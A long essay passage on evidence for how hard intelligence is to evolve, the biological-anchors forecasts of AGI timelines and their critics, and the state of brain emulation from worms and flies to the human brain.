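Shulman and Bostrom use sonar as an example to calculate how strong this kind of evidence is. Suppose sonar evolves either on every planet with observers or on only 1 per cent of them, and both theories seem equally likely at first. Finding sonar on Earth makes the first theory a hundred times as likely as the second. Octopuses and crows are similar evidence that evolution doesn't need much luck to get from a simple nervous system to learning, memory and tool use.

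The evidence from octopuses is weaker when applied to people. An octopus brain may work in a way that could never develop into human-level intelligence, much as a chess program can't learn to run a business just by getting better at chess. The ancestor we share with octopuses may also have happened to have traits that made intelligence easier to evolve. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had. Neurons seem to have evolved only once, as far as Shulman and Bostrom knew, so the evidence from octopuses can't show whether neurons were easy to evolve.

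Human-level intelligence has also evolved only once. This might mean that it is hard to evolve, or that the first species to reach it prevents others from doing so. Humans became the dominant tool-users and may have helped to wipe out the Neanderthals and other close relatives. Convergent evolution therefore rules out many ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve, but the evolution of the first neurons or the step from clever animals to humans could still have been difficult.

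### What the timing shows

The dates in Earth's history provide more evidence. Carter noticed in 1983 that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime, and thought this would be a strange coincidence if intelligence usually took about that long to evolve. Evolution and the burning of a star depend on different processes, so there is no obvious reason for them to take similar amounts of time. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) uses radioactive atoms to illustrate how unusual such matches are. Of about 3,000 types, only 38 have a half-life within a factor of ten of one year.

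So intelligence probably takes either much less time to evolve than a planet has, or much more. Carter argued that if it usually took much less, we should have appeared when the Earth was far younger. He concluded that it usually takes much more, and that we are one of the rare cases where it evolved in time. He explained this with *hard steps*, stages of evolution that are necessary for intelligence and would usually take longer than the planet remains habitable.

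The economist Robin Hanson explained how to recognise such steps by imagining someone who has to open five locks in an hour by trial and error. A lock that usually takes 100 hours will rarely open within the hour, but when it does, it is about equally likely to open at any moment in that hour, so it takes half an hour on average. The same is true of a lock that usually takes a million years, so people who hear only about the successes can't tell which lock is harder.

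If intelligence requires several hard steps, then in the cases where all of them are completed, the times at which they occur look like points scattered at random over the available time. The chance that all n steps fall within the first fraction f of that time is fⁿ. Later research suggests that Earth will become uninhabitable in about 1.1 billion years, long before the Sun dies. That makes the habitable period about 5.5 billion years, of which 80 per cent has passed. The chance of finishing this early is 80 per cent with one hard step, 21 per cent with seven, about 1 per cent with twenty, and almost zero with a hundred.

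This limits both the number of hard steps and how many could have happened recently. If there were seven and the last has just been completed, the chance that another fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is under 1 per cent. Hard steps in the distant past may not matter for engineers. They don't have to evolve cells that cooperate to form a body, because they already have computers.

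But the timing doesn't tell us how hard any one step was. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would look just like a step that usually takes 10 billion years, and it could have happened at any point, including the last 6 million years. The early origin of life is ambiguous evidence for the same reason. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) warns that if observers depend on very slow steps, early timing is "a selection effect, not a rate measurement".

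### The challenge to hard steps

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of any reason why intelligence should have been greatly delayed if it was easy to evolve. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose one in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. For most of Earth's history, the air didn't contain enough oxygen for people to live.

The air contained almost no oxygen until about 2.2 to 2.4 billion years ago, when oxygen from photosynthesis began to build up. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level, judging by the highest places where they live permanently. The air has reliably contained that much for only about 400 million years, or the last 9 per cent of Earth's history. Open fires need about 88 per cent. On this account, people evolved late because the planet was not suitable for them earlier. The lead author, Daniel Mills,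 told Reuters that "hard steps may not actually exist", as Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets* reported when the paper came out in February 2025.

Mills and colleagues also question whether events that seem to have happened once really did. They examine five popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, of complex cells, of animals and of human beings. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once acquired photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium. They then realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done it separately about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago, we would probably never have heard of them. Alternatively,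 the first species to take a step may have prevented others from taking it, as people perhaps did with other tool-users.

The paper removes Carter's main reason for ruling out easy intelligence, but doesn't show that intelligence is easy. Mills and colleagues say they haven't refuted the hard-steps model, and the five candidates are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as that model predicts. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes both models as accounts of the same history. Telescopes may eventually help decide between them, because if Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich air should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

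Carter's formula still applies to the period when people could have lived. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, that period lasts 1.4 billion years, and we appeared after about 29 per cent of it. The chance of getting through two hard steps that quickly is about 8 per cent, and for three, about 2 per cent. So even if oxygen explains the long wait, there were probably few hard steps after the air became breathable, though there could have been one very hard step.

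The oxygen account would also mean that much of the long wait had little to do with finding a design for a brain. McCarthy had suspected something similar, remarking that most of evolution seemed to have been spent on the lower levels of life.

### Evolution as an upper bound

Shulman describes evolution as setting an upper bound on difficulty, because if evolution can produce something, producing it can't be harder than repeating what evolution did. This is right, but the bound has to cover all the computation for a repetition that would be likely to work. That includes the nervous systems and the environment, multiplied by the number of planets evolution needs for a good chance of success. If most planets with life produce intelligence, the nervous systems would take roughly 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations, using the simpler models of a neuron. If one planet in a million does, the computation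 is about a million times greater. If one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does, the bound still exists in theory but is no more useful to an engineer than Levin's search through every possible program.

SIA implies that the number of planets needed for intelligence to evolve is fairly small. Without SIA, convergent evolution and the timing of evolution make many kinds of extreme difficulty less likely, but they don't limit that number. Evolution therefore moderately supports the claim that intelligence is not extraordinarily hard to find, as Shulman and Bostrom concluded, but even the favourable estimates are far beyond anyone's resources.

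An upper bound also doesn't show how much less computation another method could need. A data centre running at 10²¹ operations a second for a year does about 3 × 10²⁸ operations, less than a trillionth of Cotra's figure. Any AI system trained with that much computation or less, including one that can prove new theorems, gained its abilities with a tiny fraction of the computation that nervous systems are estimated to have done over the course of evolution. However, most of these systems learned from text written by people, so they started with the results of human evolution and culture instead of having to repeat them.

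## From the brain's computing power to a date for AGI

An upper bound on the difficulty of AGI doesn't tell us when it will arrive, but several forecasters have used figures from biology to estimate a date. The simplest method is to estimate how many operations per second the brain performs, then extend the trend in computing power to find the year when machines will match it. That year is a date for AGI only if AGI follows soon after the hardware.

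In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, whose computations scientists understood better than those of the rest of the brain. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion operations a second to do the retina's job, and multiplied that by ten thousand to get 10¹³ for the whole brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive at around the same time.

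Forecasts like this look robust because computing power grows so fast that even a big mistake about the brain moves the predicted date only slightly. An imaginary Moravec makes this point in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which he argues with real and invented forecasters. If computing power doubles every year, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is a thousand times too low puts the date only about ten years too early.

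The hardware arrived earlier than predicted, with Japan's Earth Simulator passing 10¹³ operations a second in 2002. (Yudkowsky mistakenly gives the year as 2008, when a supercomputer first passed 10¹⁵.) AGI had not followed by 2010, or by 2020.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and calculated in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would reach it in 2023. The best consumer graphics cards in 2023 cost more than $1,000 and performed roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second at normal precision, about 1/200 of Kurzweil's figure. He predicts human-level AI in 2029.

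### Cotra's anchors

A computer as fast as a brain is no more intelligent than any other computer until somebody programs or trains it. In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Cotra therefore estimated the computation needed to train a mind as well as to run one. She was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that such an AI would probably have to be about as smart as a person.

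Cotra's central guess was that such a system would perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second. She didn't know how much training it would need, so she used several anchors and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The operations a brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Network, short tasks | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
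| Network, medium tasks | The same, on tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Network, long tasks | The same, on tasks lasting months or years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The operations of all nervous systems in our evolutionary past, about 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent was for the possibility that none of the anchors was right.

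Cotra assigned most of the probability to the three network anchors, which rely on machine learning as much as on biology. Cotra gave a brain-sized network about 300 trillion weights. Experiments with much smaller networks had shown how the number of training examples needed grows with the number of weights, and extending that trend gave about 10 trillion examples. If the network runs at 10¹⁶ operations a second and each example takes one second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ operations. If the network has to work for an hour before it can get feedback, the total is 3,600 times larger, about 4 × 10³². With tasks lasting a year, it is about 3 × 10³⁶. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model when Cotra was writing, had taken about 10²³ operations.

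These totals are based on the methods of 2020. Cotra reduced them for each later year, assuming that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She then compared them with the amount of computation a developer could afford, given falling prices and rising budgets. She estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

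### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky thought that Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different quantity. In his view the date of AGI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available;
- how much people know about building minds;
- how much computing power it takes to build one with a given amount of knowledge.

Forecasters can graph the first, but the second is much harder to measure, and almost nobody knows anything about the third. Without knowing both the second and the third, forecasters can't give a reliable date, however carefully someone has studied the retina.

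The brain's computing power doesn't show how much engineers would need for AGI at any particular level of knowledge, because evolution arrived at the brain's design by methods very unlike an engineer's. Engineers might need more or less than the brain uses. Yudkowsky was confident that people who really understood minds could manage with less. A neuron typically fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a vast number of things at once, while a chip can perform a billion steps one after another in a second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing its jobs in turn, but the reverse often doesn't work, because some steps need the result of the step before.

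Yudkowsky also argued that the same reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion when applied to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI should use 20 watts, or that it would arrive once engineers could supply a machine with that much power, which they could do in the nineteenth century. People see that this is absurd because they know that brains and chips use energy very differently. Yudkowsky expects brains and AGIs to use computation just as differently. He wrote that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock", and in his view the comparison of computing power seems reasonable only because nobody knows the details of how either one uses computation.

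The 20-watt comparison is a good objection to Moravec's forecast, because he gave no strong reason why AGI should come when computers match the brain's computing power. It is a weaker objection to Cotra's. Researchers had found that neural networks improve in a regular way as developers use more computation to train them, and had found nothing similar for electric power itself. That was a reason to track computation. But the evidence came from experiments on machines, and it didn't show that a network the size of a brain would be as capable as a person.

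Yudkowsky's last argument was that an estimate based on today's methods is more likely to be too high than too low, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as the middle of the range. As knowledge accumulates, the computing power required by the most efficient known method of building a mind can only fall. He had dismissed the evolution anchor years earlier for this reason. It appealed mainly because it required no idea of how to design a mind, but people were likely to have some ideas before they had as much computing power as the anchor assumed.

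Cotra had allowed for better methods, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady halving of the computing power required could represent them. At her rate, methods would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone with 50 times the computing power should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021 using only what researchers knew in 2006, when they were just learning to train networks with more than a few layers. He thought this was plainly false, because some tasks depend on particular discoveries, and no reasonable amount of extra computing power would make up for not having them.

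He also cited the writer Charles Platt's generalisation that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away. Cotra's median estimate was 32 years away. The match is a reason for suspicion, but a sound method could also arrive at thirty years.

### A forecast in which only knowledge changes

A small example shows how much the knowledge term matters. Suppose that in 2020 the largest training run anyone can afford is 10²⁴ operations, and that this limit grows tenfold every four years. With the methods of 2020, AGI would take 10³⁶ operations. The example varies only how quickly better methods reduce that requirement.

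| Progress in methods | Year in which AGI becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2068 |
| Ten times cheaper every eight years | 2052 |
| Ten times cheaper every two years | 2036 |
| Ten times cheaper every eight years, plus one discovery in 2030 that cuts the cost a millionfold | 2036 |

In the second row, for instance, the gap is twelve orders of magnitude. Growth in affordable computation closes a quarter of an order of magnitude each year and better methods close an eighth, for a total of three-eighths, so closing the whole gap takes 32 years.

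The forecaster's knowledge of the brain and the hardware trend are the same in every row, but the dates are up to 32 years apart. If a mistake about the brain had made the requirement of 10³⁶ a hundred times too high, correcting it would move the date in the second row by only about five years.

### The first replies

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used Cotra's work to put rough bounds on the date, not to pick a year. He had already described how her forecast could be too early or too late. AGI could come later than forecast because computing power, which the forecast treats as the only major obstacle, may not be enough. Developers also have to find a way to give an AI an enormous number of tries at something like scientific research. AGI could also come sooner, because a combination of AIs might automate most of the work without anyone training a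 single giant model on the hardest tasks by trial and error.

This is a good defence of the later bound, because if a very inefficient method would work by 2052, better methods can only bring the date forward. But it doesn't support the earlier bound, which is the one Yudkowsky's argument about the direction of the error applies to.

In his 2022 review, Alexander found two of Yudkowsky's arguments most persuasive: that forecasters shouldn't use biological anchors at all, and that unpredictable leaps are more realistic than gradual improvement. He thought these arguments mostly made Cotra's forecast more uncertain, and he treated the claim that she was wrong in a particular direction as a further, stronger claim.

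### The forecast six years later

In February 2026 Alexander returned to the subject in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that most of Cotra's assumptions had held up. AI had improved mainly through more computation, as she expected, and her estimates of spending growth and falling computing prices had been close. But he no longer found a median forecast in the 2050s plausible, and he described current forecasts as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

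He traced the error mainly to Cotra's assumption that better methods made training about 30 per cent more efficient each year. The research group Epoch AI put the real figure at about 200 per cent, a threefold gain. Cotra had expected *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the mistake about methods accounts for roughly three-quarters of that gap.

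Cotra had written that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of her model. Her chief source was a study of programs that recognise objects in photographs. It found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, a program from 2012, with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every sixteen months. Cotra then assumed slower progress, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined task than on a broad one. Even without that adjustment, the gain in efficiency would have been only about 68 per cent a year. Later research found that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and AlexNet's task had become easy.

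Tom Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model in 2023, with a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it in 2025, the date moved to 2030. Alexander takes this as encouraging for forecasters, since correcting a couple of numbers turned a poor forecast into one that looks reasonable. But Crox had five years of data that Cotra didn't, and getting a plausible date after corrections doesn't show that the model can predict when AGI will arrive.

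A reply on LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that the method itself was unsound. Rough estimates usually work because errors partly cancel. If a calculation has five inputs and each is typically wrong by a factor of two, the answer will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five. But this fails if even one input is wildly wrong. An error in a growth rate is especially serious because it compounds. If a forecast assumes a 1.3-fold gain each year and the true gain is threefold, it will be off by a factor of more than 4,000 after ten years.

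The reply also objects to the evolution anchor, because tiny worms called nematodes account for more than 90 per cent of its operations. The number of worms that ever lived has little to do with how hard it is to design a human mind. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the forecast. But that also means these anchors added no information to it.

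David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog, found a similar problem in a more central part of the model. Cotra had estimated that machines were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026) reports Schneider-Joseph's observation that Cotra based this estimate on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, whatever AI researchers had learned in between. This is close to Yudkowsky's objection that the estimate was supposed to reflect the state of knowledge but contained almost no information about it.

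### Whether there was a leap

Yudkowsky had also expected developers to reach AGI by some route that Cotra's model didn't include. Alexander found no such departure from the trend by February 2026, and he counted reasoning models like o1 as a bend in it. The LessWrong reply counts them as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It estimates that OpenAI used at most about ten times as much computation to train GPT-5 as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as their predecessor. A commenter answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training for long.

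Reasoning models gave developers a new way to turn computation into ability, which Cotra's model did not include. But they are still large neural networks trained by making many small adjustments to their weights. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that if AGI came as early as 2025, the technology might well be similar to what already existed, and Cotra's forecast would have failed for some other reason. It did fail for another reason, because it underestimated the pace of ordinary improvement. Yudkowsky was right that her date was too late, but the leap he considered the most likely reason hasn't clearly happened.

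### How fast methods improve

Yudkowsky said that nobody knew how to graph the growth of knowledge. Researchers have since tried, usually by measuring how much less computation an AI system needs each year to reach the same level of ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three similar estimates, in which the computation needed halves every six to eight months. Efficiency therefore grows roughly three- to fourfold a year, close to the third row of the worked example.

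Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a decline of several times a year, "possibly even ten times or more". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates a 16- to 60-fold gain a year, based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation so far. In the worked example, those rates would bring the date forward to 2028 or 2026.

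Some estimates are lower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times more efficient, which is slightly less than a doubling each year.

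Experiments on small models may understate how fast methods improve. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that new methods save a larger share of the computation as models get bigger, and Patel and Han think the main value of better designs was to make very large training runs possible. If so, we can't cleanly separate the growth of knowledge from the growth of computing power, although Cotra's model and the worked example both treat them separately. Even the best-studied part of the knowledge term is uncertain by a factor of about thirty a year.

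### The loss curves of 2026

New evidence came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the third model.

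Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Extra computation normally reduces loss by less and less, so a sudden acceleration suggests that OpenAI used better methods, spent much more on pretraining, or both.

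The LessWrong user gw offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power took effect within a few months. On this account, better methods still caused part of the fall, but the new slope reflects this backlog rather than a lasting change of pace. The measurements are also limited, since OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text and a change in how models divide text into pieces may have affected the scores (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

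Pretraining loss also misses much of what developers learn. Mowshowitz notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows a similar falling curve for Anthropic's models and explains that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Pretraining loss alone would therefore not have shown what OpenAI learned in developing o1.

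Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about five months at the new pace or about three years at the old one. Like Moravec's forecast, this one combines a threshold with a trend, but its threshold comes from observing machines rather than the retina. It still depends on knowing which abilities appear at which loss, and Yudkowsky commented on Pachocki's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted that.

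### What the brain contributed

Cotra was right about the most important thing in her model, that more computation and steadily better methods would keep producing more capable AI. She also published her assumptions in enough detail for others to find the mistake. Yudkowsky was right that the date depended mostly on knowledge, that biology provided almost no information about the date, and that Cotra's median was too late. But he gave no rate of progress or date of his own, so his argument was much harder to prove wrong than hers and much less useful for planning.

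Neither result depended much on the brain. Alexander describes the gap that Cotra's model had to cross as about twelve orders of magnitude. Crossing it takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than twelve at 10.7-fold. At the faster rate, being wrong about the target by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only three years. The anchors cover a much wider range, from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations, and choosing between them requires evidence about how machines learn. By 2023 developers had trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, around twenty times as many as a brain performs while growing up, and it still could not do many things that an adult can.

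## Copying the brain as a way to get a design

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks imagines flight researchers from the 1890s who travel by time machine to the 1980s and spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. They return convinced that artificial flight is possible on a grand scale, and try to duplicate what they saw. They make great progress on tilted seats and double-glazed windows, and expect to succeed once they work out how to make plastic. A few of them saw an engine with its cover off and are preoccupied with it.

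Rodney Brooks imagined flight researchers from the 1890s who travel forward in time and ride in a Boeing 747. They study a working aircraft but can't tell which of its features make it fly. Brooks thought AI researchers were in the same position with human intelligence. He believed nobody yet understood it well enough to divide it into the right parts, so he wanted the field to begin with complete but simple robots.

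The travellers could have learned more by removing parts of the plane to see what happened, but this can mislead too. A 747 can keep flying with any one of its four engines shut down, so someone who tested them one at a time might conclude that it needs none of them. Losing a cabin window at cruising height forces the pilot to descend at once, which makes windows look essential, yet the cargo version has none along its main deck. An engineer who already knew what wings and engines do would avoid both mistakes, but the travellers were hoping to get that knowledge from the plane.

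### Copying, explaining and borrowing

People who hope to use the brain to build AGI have tried to copy the brain, to explain it and to borrow ideas from it. Copying, or *brain emulation*, means scanning a particular brain and simulating it in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. A successful emulation would amount to a recipe, because it would think even if nobody understood how. Explaining the brain, or *reverse engineering* it, would produce a design. Borrowing is less ambitious. An engineer tries an idea from neuroscience in a machine and keeps it if it helps.

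Emulation would avoid the travellers' problem if it copied everything, since nobody would then need to know what matters. But nobody can copy every molecule, so the builders of an emulation have to choose which biological details to include. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says that which details a faithful copy needs is still an open question. Candidates include hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the proteins at each connection between neurons.

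They also require an emulation to produce its behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. A language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

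### The worm

A *connectome* is a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers published the first one in 1986, for the worm *C. elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. They worked on it for fifteen years, tracing neurons through printed microscope images with coloured pens. They combined images from several animals, so the map doesn't describe any single worm.

Almost forty years later, Zanichelli and colleagues found no emulation of the whole worm. OpenWorm, a collaborative project that began in 2011, had a model that could crawl, but its simulated neurons drove the body without feedback from it. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, added this feedback and could zigzag towards an attractive chemical. It contained 136 of the worm's neurons, and its makers had adjusted the connection strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

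The worm's wiring diagram shows where neurons connect but not how strongly one affects another. In 2023 researchers measured these effects for 23,433 pairs of neurons by activating neurons with light and watching how others responded. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring would suggest, because neurons also release chemicals that affect neurons they aren't connected to. Biologists have matched 461 pairs of these signalling molecules and receptors in the worm, but no simulation in the 2025 report included them. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their connections.

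One alternative is to ignore the biology and train a network to predict the worm's neural activity from recordings. A model trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict activity for up to about twenty seconds. Its developers' results suggest that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### The fly

Work on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections, or *synapses*. Software traced the neurons, and correcting its mistakes took 33 person-years.

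Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model in the simplest way they could. They treated every neuron as the same device, which adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Below the threshold, the voltage V follows

τ × dV/dt = (V₀ − V) + I

where V₀ is the resting voltage, τ sets how quickly V returns to it, and I is the input from other neurons. The strength of each connection is w × s × n. Here n is the number of synapses on the map, s is +1 or −1 depending on whether the sending neuron excites or inhibits others, and w is a constant that is the same for the whole brain. That constant was the only number the researchers fitted.

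Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fire. Of 164 predictions that researchers could check against experiments, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91 per cent were right. For these circuits at least, the wiring contains a lot of information about what the brain does.

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, went much further, writing in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy" (Andregg, 2026). The company's video showed a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. But 91 per cent is also the score of Shiu's model, which had no body, so the figure probably doesn't measure how the virtual fly behaved.

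Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the limits. The brain model sent a handful of signals for actions such as turning, speeding up and grooming, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The team had chosen by hand how strongly each signal affected the body. The activity in the visual system was "somewhat 'decorative'" because it had little influence on what the fly did.

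### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Neuroscientists at the University of Washington tested how much such a video can prove. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes how Tuthill, Bing Brunton and two colleagues linked the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. They trained an extra network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. Realistic behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model works like the animal, especially if training may have compensated for the model's errors.

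In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body the way Eon's was. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

The same confusion returned in September. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and people were soon posting videos of fly brains playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined how these worked and found that the fly playing Beat Saber made little use of what it saw and had been trained so heavily on one music track that it couldn't play others.

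In an October study, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from a female fly without training any of them, and put the network in a virtual body. The network had to find 32 sources of odour placed behind walls in nine arenas. They also made a comparison that Eon's demonstration had lacked, by testing a scrambled network in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners.

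| What controlled the body | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| The fly's wiring | 95% |
| The scrambled wiring | 18% |
| A random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| The fly's own leg commands, replayed with its senses off | 2% |

This is much better evidence than a lifelike video, because the scrambled network had the same body and the same rules connecting it to the world. The difference must come from which neurons are connected to which. But people had written those rules, including the one that converted neural firing into steps. Under that rule, stronger signals to the legs on one side made the virtual fly turn away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

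The failures are just as useful. Minnick and colleagues tested fifteen pathways whose jobs biologists already knew, and only seven fully passed. The signal for an escape jump died out before it reached the leg muscle. In a real fly, that signal crosses an electrical junction that the map leaves out, and when the researchers added one, the signal reached the muscle. An odour also activated 68 per cent of the cells that store memories of smells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. To lower that share, they had to cut one class of connections to 15 per cent of the strength that the synapse counts implied.

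Other researchers are replacing the hand-written rules with anatomy. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a Janelia model of a fruit fly, shown at a conference in November. The model connects each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles to the neurons that sense them. When the team prompted the virtual fly to turn, a group of neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord showed activity like that in a real fly making the same turn.

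### From flies to people

Nobody had fully emulated a fly by the end of 2026, but the goal looks reachable. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that models of the brains of animals with fewer than a million neurons could be built within the decade for the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It names experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of computers and algorithms. As of 2025, researchers had not recorded more than 90 per cent of the brain's neurons at once in any animal.

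A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and images detailed enough to trace them would fill at least two billion terabytes. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging even a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and correcting the tracing by hand another $7–21 billion. Better software has since made the correction much cheaper. But recording every neuron in a living mammal may be physically impossible, so researchers would have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure, which they can't yet do reliably even in a worm.

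The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away". A working emulation would immediately meet most definitions of AGI. Its makers could copy it, speed it up and experiment on it without limit. But they would have to understand how it worked before they could redesign it, and even unlimited experiments may not give them that understanding.

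### Neuroscience on a microchip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and the Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. Enthusiasts had already photographed it under a microscope, mapped all 3,510 transistors and their connections, and used the map to build a simulation that could run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as if they were three behaviours of an animal, and could record every transistor at every moment.

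They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, so a careless researcher might announce the discovery of a *Donkey Kong* transistor. In fact these transistors do general jobs, such as helping to add numbers, which one game happened to need at that point. The other methods had similar trouble:

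| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing activity with the picture | Transistors that respond to the brightness of the latest dot on the screen | The ones examined don't directly control brightness |
| Averaging activity over an area | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
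| Checking which areas predict the activity of others | In *Pitfall*, no influence of one memory area on another | The influence exists |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Signals that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both are real, but they don't explain how it computes |

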